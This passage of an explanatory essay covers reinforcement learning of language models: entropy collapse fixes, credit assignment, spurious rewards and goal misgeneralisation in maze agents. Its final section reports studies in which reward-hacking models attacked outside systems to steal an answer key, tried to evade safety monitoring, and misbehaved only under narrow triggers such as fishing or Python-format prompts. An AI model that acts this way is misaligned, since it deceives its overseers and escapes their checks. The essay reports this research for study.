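An *entropy bonus* adds α × H to the quantity that training maximises, where H is the model's entropy and α sets the strength of the bonus. It encourages variety of every kind, including varied mistakes and nonsense. It is also hard to tune. When Cui and colleagues set α to 0.001 or less, the bonus had little effect on entropy, and at 0.01 entropy exploded. At 0.005 entropy was stable, but the model did no better than with other methods.

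The adaptive bonus that kept Qwen2.5-Math-7B near its original entropy avoids some of this trouble. The training code applies the bonus only when entropy is below the target. It strengthens the bonus slightly at each step while entropy stays below the target, then weakens it once entropy recovers. This improved accuracy, so Cui and colleagues' failure with a fixed bonus doesn't rule out bonuses in general. However, the adaptive bonus still encourages useful and useless alternatives alike.

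A related method penalises the model for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before training. This preserves the reference's behaviour, good or bad. In Cui and colleagues' tests, the penalty stabilised entropy but reduced accuracy. NVIDIA found a very small penalty helpful, and suggests that it suits models that can reason well before reinforcement learning. NVIDIA periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model so that the penalty would not block further progress. It also tried sampling answers more randomly, but this only delayed the collapse in entropy.

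### Asymmetric clipping

Clipping normally uses the same setting to limit increases and decreases in a token's probability. The upper limit mainly restrains rare tokens that appeared in right answers, so raising it lets their probabilities increase further. With an upper setting of 0.28 instead of 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 can reach 0.0128, rather than 0.012, before the incentive to increase it stops. The lower limit stops training from reducing the probabilities of rare tokens in wrong answers too far at once.

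*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested the two limits by removing one at a time. Entropy rose without the upper limit and fell without the lower one. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, setting the upper limit to 0.28 prevented the collapse and increased entropy, while loosening the lower limit by the same amount made the collapse worse.

Asymmetric clipping is more selective than an entropy bonus because it favours rare tokens only if they were part of a successful answer. But it can't help with a method the model never tried. The right setting may also change during training, and Petrenko and colleagues propose a version that adjusts the clipping limits as training proceeds.

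### Limits based on covariance

Cui and colleagues' remedy limits updates on the few tokens that reduce entropy most. For each token, they multiply how far its log-probability is above the batch average by how far its advantage is above the batch average. The product is large for likely tokens in right answers and unlikely tokens in wrong ones. One version, Clip-Cov, excludes a random selection of tokens with large products from the model update. The other, KL-Cov, penalises changes to the probabilities of the tokens with the largest products.

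Very few tokens need this treatment. At the start of one run, the product averaged 0.003 over all tokens but 3.1 over the top 0.2%. That group alone contributed about 0.006 to the overall average, and the other tokens, whose products were negative on balance, brought it down to 0.003.

The most extreme products probably come from unlikely tokens in wrong answers. The top 0.02% averaged 5.65. With eight answers per problem, the advantage cannot exceed 2.65, so a token that the model was certain of could reach 5.65 only if the average entropy were above 2.1, equivalent to more than eight effective choices at every position. That seems far too high for a model that can already do mathematics. Yu and colleagues' results also suggest this. For most of their methods, the top 1% of tokens accounted for 70% to 93% of the positive covariance in wrong answers, but only 5% to 13% in right ones.

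If so, these limits largely protect unlikely tokens from being penalised, much as the lower clipping limit does. This could preserve promising steps in wrong answers, but also mistakes.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* instead traces the entropy collapse mainly to tokens in correct answers, and proposes giving those tokens less weight. The two accounts may be compatible, since each rewarded token could contribute little while together they contribute more.

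The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, from two experiments. The averages for Cui and colleagues are recalculated from their seven test scores, because their printed averages differ from the mean of those scores by up to 1.3 points.

| Method | Cui and colleagues, 7B | Cui and colleagues, 32B | Yu and colleagues, 3B | Yu and colleagues, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.1 | 45.2 | 24.4 | 31.7 |
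| Higher upper clipping limit | 39.8 | 46.5 | 24.4 | 33.4 |
| Clip-Cov | 41.7 | 50.6 | 27.8 | 28.6 |
| KL-Cov | 41.1 | 51.6 | 23.4 | 35.7 |

(Yu and colleagues' version of the higher clipping limit, called DAPO, includes some other changes. The two experiments used different tests, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.)

In Cui and colleagues' experiment, both of their methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, beat GRPO, and by more in the larger model. After entropy levelled off under GRPO, it was more than ten times as high under KL-Cov. Raising the clipping limit helped early on, but training later became unstable. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, Clip-Cov was the best of these four methods for the small model and the worst for the large one, while KL-Cov was the worst for the small model and the best for the large one. Some of their tests had only 30 problems, so one more correct answer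 raises the score on such a test by more than three points.

The 28.6 for Clip-Cov comes from just before the run failed. Over the next 400 steps, accuracy on MATH500 dropped from above 60% to 0.2%. This happened as the model's answers grew until they hit the length limit and it almost stopped giving final answers in the required form. By then nearly every answer in a group was wrong, so GRPO had hardly any differences in reward to learn from.

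*What Broke & Why* recommends Clip-Cov but describes similar limits in its own training runs. One run without Clip-Cov kept its entropy, but its accuracy fluctuated without settling. A run that used Clip-Cov did well early on, but the length of its answers later collapsed. In other runs, low entropy accompanied real improvement.

### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

All of these methods work on the current policy, which may already produce a useful alternative so rarely that a policy gradient would take a very long time to bring it back. Engineers can avoid the wait if they have saved a copy of the model, called a *checkpoint*, from before the alternative became rare.

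Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, used this approach for agents that answer questions by searching the web and examining images over 75 or more steps. An early choice determines which sources the agent will ever see, so a small loss of variety at each step can remove whole lines of research. The researchers intervened only when entropy kept falling after reward had stopped improving. They then returned to the last checkpoint before the collapse and resumed training with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate.

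Rolling back preserves everything the model could do at the checkpoint, including methods it had rarely used, but discards what it learned afterwards. It also depends on noticing the collapse in time, and it can't recover anything lost before the checkpoint. In their main run, Tai and colleagues resumed training from step 20. They evaluated the resumed model at step 25 with a budget of 75 steps per task, so its score may partly reflect the larger budget.

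## Language models given one reward for a whole answer

GRPO rewards a language model only for its final answer, which may come after thousands of tokens. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens per problem on the 2025 AIME, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment in language models. GRPO gives every token the same advantage, whereas an eligibility trace would give less credit to the earlier ones. If the model picks a good method early on, later makes a pointless remark, and then gets the right answer, the method and the remark get equal credit.

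### Averaging over many answers

Training can still tell the two apart, because the pointless remark will also turn up in wrong answers. Suppose a model starts half of its answers with "First" and half with "Let's", and the choice has no effect on whether it gets the answer right. In a group with four right and four wrong answers, "First" might happen to open three of the right ones and only one of the wrong ones. The difference between its share of the right answers and its share of the wrong ones has a standard deviation of

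√(0.25/4 + 0.25/4) = 0.35,

or 35 percentage points. With 400 right and 400 wrong answers, the standard deviation is only 3.5 points.

Now suppose the model also chooses evenly between two methods, one of which gives the right answer 60% of the time and the other 40%. On average, the better method accounts for 60% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, a difference of 20 points. In about 17% of groups with four right and four wrong answers, the better method is more common among the wrong answers than among the right ones, so the update favours the worse method. With 400 of each, the expected difference is nearly six standard deviations.

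A model rarely answers the same problem hundreds of times during training, so most of this averaging happens across problems. It should work best for choices that come up in many problems, such as whether to check a result. A choice that matters in only one problem may get its credit from a single noisy group.

Averaging also can't separate the effects of choices that always occur together. If a model writes "Let me verify" whenever it checks its work and at no other time, the phrase gets as much credit as the checking, just as the cat's useless turn to the left got credit.

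### Tokens where the model has a real choice

Tokens with the same advantage don't all change by the same amount. In the ten-action policy, rewarding an action raised its score in proportion to its advantage times one minus its probability. By that rule, a token with a probability of 0.5 gets half the full increase, and a token with a probability of 0.999 gets a thousandth.

A language model's choice of most tokens is close to certain. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B answer AIME problems, and measured the entropy of its policy at more than a million tokens. Entropy was below 0.01 at about half of them. Only 20% had an entropy above 0.672, which is about the entropy of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

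The researchers call these high-entropy tokens "forks". Many were words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose", which can send the reasoning in a new direction. The tokens with the lowest entropy often just completed a word or a formula. The model did much better when the researchers made it choose more randomly only at the forks than when they did so only at the other tokens, where added randomness could produce nonsense. Making it choose less randomly did more harm at the forks than elsewhere.

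They then trained three Qwen3 base models on mathematics with a variant of GRPO. In each batch, the training code ranked the tokens by the policy's entropy at each token and updated the model using only the top 20%, though the other tokens still affected whether an answer was right.

| Model size (parameters) | Average score, all tokens | Average score, top 20% only | Gain on the 2025 AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
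| 8 billion | 53.7 | 54.2 | 0.8 |
| 14 billion | 61.4 | 64.4 | 4.8 |
| 32 billion | 66.6 | 70.7 | 11.0 |

(The averages cover six mathematics tests, with 16 answers per problem.)

Training on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy did no harm, and it helped the larger models most. The smallest model did much worse when trained on only the other 80%. Keeping the top 10% or 50% instead of 20% made little difference to that model.

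Training only on forks also made the models' answers longer, which could have raised their scores by letting them reason for longer. But this doesn't explain why the largest model gained most, because its answers grew by 24%, compared with 60% for the middle model. Three sizes from one family are also weak evidence of a trend. Wang, Yu and colleagues again found an advantage for training on forks with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, but they considered this result less convincing because the model's scores were so low.

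Training seems to change what a model does at its forks more than where the forks are. After 1,360 steps, about 87% of the 14-billion-parameter model's highest-entropy positions were the same as before training. The tokens that started with the highest entropy also tended to gain the most. These runs used the higher upper clipping limit, which helps to prevent entropy collapse, so entropy at the forks might not stay high under ordinary GRPO.

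### Rewards that carry no information

If training works by separating decisive choices from incidental ones, a reward unrelated to the answer should teach a model nothing. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They changed the rule for giving rewards and kept the training problems the same, except for one reward that they tested on only some of the problems. The model began with a score of 49.4% on MATH500, and after 300 steps it had gained:

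| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model gave most often before training | 27.1 |
| That same most common answer, using only problems where it was wrong | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (each answer had a 50% chance) | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the box that the instructions asked for | 13.8 |

The random reward can't have worked just because most of the rewarded answers were right. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so if most of the rewarded answers are right, most of the penalised ones are right too.

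The model's style of reasoning did change. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised the score to about 59.5%, accounting for roughly half of the gain.

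Shao and colleagues tested whether the code was helping by making the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, was less accurate when its answers included code, and the same opening sentence lowered its score from 41.6% to 22.2%.

With the true reward, the use of code also rose sharply at first, but then gradually fell as the model got better at reasoning in words. This looks like the transient increases in Tang and colleagues' mice, since the model did more of something that usually went with success, then relied on it less. A random reward can't systematically produce this decline, because it doesn't reward better alternatives more.

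Random rewards didn't raise scores in every model. Scores for Llama models and OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, mostly stayed level or fell under the spurious rewards. But *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* reports that random rewards consistently lowered entropy, a sign of narrowing behaviour, in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models. So narrowing seems to need no information from the reward, and whether it helps depends on which habit the model narrows onto. Skinner's pigeons were also rewarded whatever they did, but these models began with strong habits from their earlier training.

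### How random rewards can narrow a policy

Under the covariance formula, random rewards should leave entropy unchanged on average, because they favour likely and unlikely tokens equally. But clipping's upper limit lowers entropy, and its lower limit raises it. In the clipping study's experiments with random rewards, the upper limit had the stronger effect when both limits were set to 0.2, so entropy fell. Without the upper limit, entropy rose.

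With true rewards, entropy fell even without the upper limit, but it fell more with the limit. The narrowing in ordinary training therefore comes partly from the reward and partly from the limit, a safeguard that does not depend on which answers are right.

The effect also depends on the model already having strong preferences. Clipping had no consistent effect on entropy when the researchers started from a network with random weights, whose choices were close to even. In one pretrained Qwen model, by contrast, the most likely token had a probability of at least 0.7 at 88% of positions before reinforcement learning began.

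Random rewards can also change entropy without clipping. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that, without clipping, when a model chooses between two options, random rewards should lower entropy on average if the likelier option has a probability below about 82%, and raise it if the probability is higher. The covariance formula misses this because it leaves out the smaller effects that depend on the square of the step size.

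### Why the scores rose

Shao and colleagues originally did not identify the exact mechanism. In their February 2026 revision, they attribute the gains to clipping, which strengthens behaviours that are already common, and warn that such gains may not reflect a real improvement in ability. When they removed clipping, training with random rewards did not produce the same rise in code use and accuracy within 650 steps, although results varied widely between runs.

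Chen and colleagues found nearly the opposite in repeated runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Scores often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Entropy rose in the runs without clipping, so narrowing of the policy can't explain the improvement.

They also argue that clipping is too weak to matter, since it affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They estimate that the rest of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the part that comes from clipping. Their runs without clipping are better evidence than this comparison. With random rewards, the larger part of the signal pushes in a different direction each time and averages out to zero, so a small but consistent push from clipping could still add up.

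Chen and colleagues' explanation is that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. In a group of 16 answers with 8 right, correct rewards would give the right answers a combined advantage of 4, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In a stronger model's group, with 14 right, the combined advantage would be 1.75. By their formula, random rewards reduce this advantage by 4 on average in the first group and by 1.75 in the second. The reduction is smaller in the second group only because the advantage was smaller to begin with, and in both groups the right answers end up with no advantage on average. This can help explain why the scores of strong models fluctuate less, but not why they rise.

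The experiments suggest that a model's starting ability matters. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, improved from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of random rewards without clipping, but then the run became unstable and the model's score dropped sharply. It also improved with clipping. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B didn't make similar gains in Chen and colleagues' runs, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B made little progress when they trained it on harder problems.

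Another possible explanation is that the model had already seen the test. According to Chen and colleagues, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found substantial contamination of MATH500 in the Qwen-Math models, meaning that test problems had probably been in their training data. If so, random rewards might only make memorised solutions more common. Shao and colleagues' results on the 2025 AIME, whose problems are newer than the models' training data, partly support this. The true reward had a clear advantage on that test, and the other rewards changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

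*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looked for such memorisation inside the network and traced the gains to particular layers. However, its tests counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would include questions the model had really learned to solve. Contamination is also unlikely to explain all the gains. The same test may have been in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's training data, yet that model didn't gain in the same way in Chen and colleagues' runs.

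The starting score could also be too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that models trained to reason better should at least beat the original model when it is given a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training. Shao and colleagues themselves found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was very sensitive to its prompt, and that even meaningless placeholder text could improve its score considerably. Some of the apparent gain from training may therefore be ability that a different prompt would have revealed.

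None of these explanations accounts for all the results, and several could be true at once. The version of the paper for ICML, a machine-learning conference, recommends including runs with spurious rewards as a control. If a new method raises a model's score by 22 points and random rewards raise it by 21, the method's reward may have contributed very little.

### Procedure before strategy

The gridworld agent learned a rough direction before it learned to find the cheese. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes what looks like the reverse order in language models. According to the paper, a model first becomes reliable at low-level procedure, such as arithmetic and formatting, and only then improves its high-level strategy.

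To separate planning from execution, they collected phrases of three to five words from successful solutions and grouped those with similar meanings. They assumed that widely used phrases, such as "let's try a different approach", guide the reasoning, so they kept the groups that appeared in the most solutions. They counted tokens in these phrases as planning and all others as execution.

They followed eight models, some of which also handled images. Uncertainty over execution tokens typically fell sharply early in training, then levelled off. Meanwhile, planning phrases became more varied, from the start in the Qwen models and after an initial decline in Llama. Answers got longer and accuracy kept improving.

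The first phase was short or absent in the stronger models, which had probably mastered procedure already. The errors fit the account less well. The researchers used another language model, GPT-4o, to sort failed answers by cause, and planning errors fell more than other errors in every model they show. In Qwen2.5-7B, the other errors didn't fall at all. If the model had mastered procedure first, its calculation mistakes should have become rarer. Wang, Xu and colleagues suggest that its calculations did improve but that a wrong plan still led to a wrong answer, which is possible, though their data don't test it.

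Greater variety in planning phrases also doesn't have to mean more strategies for each problem, because the researchers pooled phrases across all the problems. For example, if there are four equally common kinds of problem, each suited to a different strategy, a model that picks strategies at random will use each one about a quarter of the time. A model that always picks the suitable strategy will do the same, so the two will have the same pooled entropy. A rise in this measure could therefore mean that the model has learned when to use each strategy, which is stimulus specificity. It could also mean that longer answers contain a wider range of stock phrases. Yu and colleagues compared strategies within the same problem and found that training slightly reduced the number of strategies.

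These results count against the idea that learners always settle the overall plan before the details. But they are consistent with the broader pattern that learners pick up what works almost everywhere before what works only in particular situations. Careful arithmetic helps with nearly every problem, so nearly every reward gives the model some evidence about it. A strategy such as splitting a problem into cases helps with some problems and wastes time on others. Arithmetic is therefore more like the gridworld agent's habit of heading up and left, or AlphaZero's early reliance on counting pieces, than like a fine detail added at the end.

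Language models also start reinforcement learning with many strategies learned from human writing. The gridworld agent started with none, so the order in which each improves may reflect what it could do beforehand.

### Giving more credit to planning

Wang, Xu and colleagues used their findings to change how GRPO assigns credit. Their method, HICRA, raises the advantage of every planning token by 20% of its absolute value, so an advantage of 1 becomes 1.2 and an advantage of −1 becomes −0.8. HICRA needs a list of phrases, but no extra answers or second model. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, it raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 60.0% with GRPO to 65.1%, but on Llama-3.1-8B it did worse than GRPO on two of six tests.

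HICRA favours planning phrases even if they don't help. Suppose a phrase appears equally often in right answers, which have an advantage of 1, and wrong answers, which have an advantage of −1. Under GRPO the phrase's average advantage is zero. HICRA changes the two values to 1.2 and −0.8, which average 0.2, so the phrase becomes more common. That might encourage useful exploration, but it could also teach a model to talk about planning without planning better.

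Entropy is an unreliable substitute for a list of phrases when identifying planning tokens. More than half of the planning tokens had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of the high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Most of the others seem to reflect choices of wording or calculation. Training on high-entropy tokens therefore concentrates credit where the model could have written something else, whether or not that would have changed the result.

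### Finer ways to assign credit

Other methods try to measure how much each part of an answer contributed. Zhang's survey covers 56 such methods published between January 2024 and July 2026, along with 13 related papers. It doesn't rank the methods, because their experiments differ too much to compare.

One approach is to reward each step of the reasoning. A second model, called a *process reward model*, scores the steps, so a sound step can get credit even if a later mistake makes the answer wrong. This gives the learner much more information per answer, but someone has to train the second model and run it on every step. Its scores can also be misleading, because a step that looks sensible may contribute nothing. If the process reward model gives higher scores to confident explanations, the policy can get more reward by writing them.

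Another approach is to learn a *value estimate*, a prediction of how likely the model is to succeed from its current position. Each token or step then gets credit for how much it changes the prediction, much like the prediction error in dopamine cells. If the estimated chance of success is 30% before a step and 80% after it, the step gets a credit of 0.5. GRPO became popular partly because it saves memory by not needing the second network that makes these predictions.

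An accurate estimate of whether a model will succeed can still credit the wrong part of its answer. Suppose a model tends to write "this is a standard problem" when the problem is easy. Because the phrase predicts success, the estimate may rise when it appears, and the phrase then gets credit for a success that is due to the problem being easy. Zhang argues that researchers should treat value estimates and step scores only as proxies for a token's real contribution unless they have checked them against what happens when the model does something else.

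One way to check a step's contribution is to have the model finish the answer many times from the same point, with and without the step. If 6 of 20 attempts succeed without the step and 16 of 20 with it, the estimated contribution is again 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.14. That is precise enough to detect a decisive step, but not one that adds a few percentage points. When about half the attempts succeed, reducing the standard error to 0.02 would take about 1,250 attempts with the step and 1,250 without it for each step checked.

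For agents that use tools, a natural unit of credit is the *turn*, which is one response from the model and whatever happens as a result. Zhang cites a set-up in which agents that fix software averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. If such an agent makes a bad tool call on its third turn and fails, GRPO penalises the dozens of sensible turns that follow as much as the bad call. Turn-level credit can single out the bad call, but it may not show which tokens within that turn caused the failure.

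Testing a turn by trying an alternative is also harder than testing a line of mathematics, because a researcher has to restore the files, web pages and other surroundings as well as the text. Even in a purely written answer, feeding the same text back into a model doesn't always recreate its exact internal state, which adds some noise to the comparison.

Without such a test, a record of what the agent did may not show whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent clicks "Save" in half of its attempts and "Submit" in the other half, always depending on a feature of the website that the record leaves out, and succeeds every time. "Submit" might have worked in every attempt and "Save" in only half of them, or the reverse. Both possibilities produce the same record, so collecting more attempts of the same kind would not show which is true.

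## What trained agents do outside their training conditions

A record of successful attempts may not show which action made them succeed or what the agent was aiming for. Suppose an agent learns to find cheese in a maze, and the cheese is always in the top-right corner. After enough training, the agent gets there every time. Its behaviour has become very specific, but it may have learned to go wherever the cheese is or to go to the top-right corner.

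### Two goals that earn the same reward

When the cheese is always in the same corner of the training mazes, a policy that heads for the cheese and a policy that heads for the corner make the same moves and earn the same reward, so both have zero regret. *CoinRun* (2023) formalises this for a video game in which a coin always lies at the right-hand end of the level. On those levels, "get the coin" and "go right" are the same reward function. A policy gradient compares the rewards of different actions, so it can't favour one goal over the other when both always require the same action. Longer training doesn't help, because more mazes of the same kind contain no new evidence about which goal the designer meant.

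In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a navigation task with cheese always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. Going to the cheese and going to the corner had looked the same until then. According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Evan Hubinger suggested this kind of task in 2019. In *CoinRun*, the trained agent got stuck jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

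In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent is still competent outside its training conditions but pursues something its designer didn't intend. Researchers therefore have to measure competence separately from preference. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a trained agent took 4 steps on average to reach an object in a small maze, while a random one took 96. The random agent still usually reached an object before time ran out, so counting only arrivals would have made the two look similar. The goal in that experiment was a yellow line, and an agent that goes to anything yellow has misgeneralised only if the designer wanted it to seek lines rather than yellow objects.

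More varied training can help. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports that an agent trained with the coin placed at random within the last 20% of each level went for coins anywhere in the level. Varying the position within a small area isn't always enough, though. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes a network trained with the cheese anywhere in a block of 5 by 5 cells at the top right of the maze. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the network went to it in some mazes and to the top-right corner in others.

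### Agents trained on coloured shapes

If several goals are consistent with the reward, something else must determine which one the agent learns. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) systematically varied the training history of small agents to find out what it is.

Each agent saw an 8-by-8 maze as an image and moved up, down, left or right. The maze contained a goal object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching it gave a reward of 1, and every other step gave −0.1. The rollout ended when the agent reached the goal or after 200 steps. Three colours (red, blue and black) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring) gave 12 possible goals.

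Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps. They then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps on each of the eight red and black goals, which made 108 agents in all. For some of their analysis they added 190 more, whose training mazes could also contain a distractor, an object that gave no reward. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 rollouts per pair, and recorded which object the agent reached first, if any. The pairs included one colour and two shapes that had never been goals.

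Agents trained in mazes with a single goal mostly made consistent choices when they found two objects there. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs of objects to give each object a score for each agent, much as chess ratings score players. The scores predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. So an agent that prefers A to B and B to C usually prefers A to C. This figure doesn't show that anyone could have predicted those preferences from the agent's training.

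The agents' preferences depended on their training, but they didn't simply pursue their latest goal. Shape generally mattered more than colour, as earlier research on this kind of image-processing network would suggest. For example, an agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things. But an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly favoured diamonds. Black, the colour of the maze walls, mattered least.

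Preferences for early goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature had brought it any reward for 3 million steps. When the two goals shared a feature, the old preference hindered the formation of a new one. After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, an agent favoured red more strongly than before, but favoured crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

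### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young's method, *latent policy gradients*, simulates training by updating a handful of numbers instead of the network's 4.8 million parameters. Each colour and each shape has a value, and an object's value v is the sum of its colour's value and its shape's value. If the only alternative is to reach nothing, the method predicts that the agent reaches the object with probability exp(v)/(1 + exp(v)).

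The simulation applies a policy gradient to these values, one training stage after another. It includes an entropy bonus of strength τ, so the goal's value stops changing once it reaches 1/τ. If a stage runs until then, each feature f of the goal changes by

Δvalue(f) = k(f) / (k(colour) + k(shape)) × (1/τ − v),

where k is a feature's learning rate and v is the goal's value before the stage. (The full method also lets training on one feature raise or lower the values of others. It has 57 adjustable numbers, which are the same for all 298 agents.)

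Brown and Young's fit gives learning rates of about 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds, and a limit of 1.43. If all the values start at zero and features don't affect each other, the formula gives:

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.01 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.42 |

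Training on the red diamond first leaves crosses with less than half the value they would otherwise have, because red already provides more than half of the value needed for the new goal. The value of diamonds stays at 0.63 because the later stage doesn't involve them. Given a green diamond and a green cross, this simplified agent would choose the diamond about 55% of the times it reached either, even though it had trained on crosses more recently.

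The formula has the same form as the Rescorla–Wagner rule, and the low value for crosses is an example of blocking. Brown and Young point out the resemblance. An early preference also has an advantage here, as it does in the rich-get-richer effect, but this time because the older feature leaves less for the new one to gain, even if the agent tries the new one just as often.

### How good the predictions were

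Brown and Young measured error by KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies exactly. They compared their method with versions that left something out:

| Prediction method | Error, fitted to all agents | Error on two-stage agents, fitted only to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Every outcome equally likely | 0.368 | 0.378 |
| Last stage only | 0.204 | 0.264 |
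| Both stages, order ignored | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |

The method's error rose only to 0.153 on training histories left out of the fit, so the method isn't just memorising. The version that used only the last stage had a large error, which confirms that earlier goals matter. But ignoring the order of the stages made little difference to the overall fit. Order has clear effects when two goals share a feature, and much less otherwise.

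When values are fitted to each agent's choices, without using its history, the error is 0.125 if each object's value is the sum of a colour value and a shape value, and 0.092 if each object has its own value. Some preferences therefore seem to be for particular combinations of colour and shape, although the larger number of values can also fit some noise.

In terms of simple choices, latent policy gradients picked the object that the agent reached more often in 87.71% of cases, again leaving out near-ties. This dropped to 79.03% when Brown and Young ignored rollouts in which the agent reached neither object. The version with only the last stage scored 77.28% and 71.69%. All of these figures come from the data that Brown and Young used for fitting, and they give no such percentages for agents left out of it. (Their table lists 0% for the prediction that every outcome is equally likely, because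 it never names a favourite. A coin flip would score about 50%.)

The experiment used one kind of network, one algorithm, one kind of maze and at most two training stages, with a single run for each training history. Brown and Young expect the preference for shape over colour to be peculiar to this type of network. The features in their experiment are also easy to list, whereas nobody has a complete list of the features that a language model might learn to respond to.

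### Language models that misbehave in some contexts

Language models also go through several stages of training, and what they learn in one stage can stay confined to certain contexts. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained one of Anthropic's larger models on 80 tasks in which cheating could earn reward. The model then misbehaved outside those tasks too. In simulated security tests it attacked outside systems to steal an answer key, and it tried to get round safety monitoring, though neither was part of its assigned tasks. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks. Yet the trained model appeared well behaved in tests that had no clear grader and offered no reward for misbehaving.

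*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a related result from Anthropic's 2025 paper on natural emergent misalignment. Models that had learned to exploit rewards also misbehaved in other ways. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed this misbehaviour in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

Dubiński and colleagues' experiments show how misbehaviour can become confined to a context, though they used supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning. In one, they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and included a poisonous ingredient. The other recipes were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to a set of general questions. But when the researchers changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about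 a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on a mix of 90% computer code with security flaws and 10% ordinary helpful answers. The model gave misaligned answers to general questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 25.0% of the time when the prompt also asked it to format its answer as Python code. When the researchers instead trained on the flawed code first and then on 10,000 helpful answers, the rate with the Python request was 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without it.

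The cue that triggers a trained behaviour can be superficial. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer some questions as Hitler when given the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The persona also appeared under the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means nearly the opposite but contains many of the same words. Results varied widely between training runs, and the tests also used the same distinctive answer format as training.

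On-policy training may make such effects weaker. GPT-4.1 was trained to give false answers to trivia questions. When it had written the training examples itself, 11.6% of its answers to other questions were misaligned under the exact training instruction, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them. None of its answers were misaligned under similar or opposite instructions. But one of the other models didn't benefit from learning from its own examples, and Dubiński and colleagues haven't tested full reinforcement learning.

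### Comparison with discrimination training

Jenkins and Harrison's pigeons learned that a tone mattered because outcomes differed between the tone and silence. The model learned that fish mattered in a similar way, from a difference between recipes.

Without such a contrast, behaviour spreads more widely. According to Dubiński and colleagues, GPT-4o trained only on flawed code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time in general and 65% with prompts that recalled coding, a ratio of about 3 to 1. With 10% helpful answers mixed in, the ratio was more than 60 to 1. In the pigeon researchers' terms, the relative gradient became much steeper, although misbehaviour in the coding context became less common too. (These figures come from different experiments, so the comparison is rough.)

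The comparison with discrimination training in pigeons is only an analogy. A pigeon in that training can peck during the silence and learn that it gets nothing. Safety training in chat may never give a model the chance to cheat on an agentic task, so the training can't withhold reward for cheating. This is more like teaching the pigeon a second response in a different box and hoping that it stops pecking in the first box.

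A generalisation gradient also needs a scale of distance that doesn't depend on the animal's response, such as the pitch of a tone. There is no agreed scale for how far a fishing trip or a road trip is from a fish recipe. And the pigeon experiments tracked one trained response, whereas the language models misbehaved in ways that were absent from their training examples.

The closest match is Brown and Young's training with distractors, where an agent could go to either of two objects but only one gave a reward. If both were red, the agent could only use shape to tell them apart. In their method, an agent that sometimes goes to the distractor learns to value the distractor's features less.

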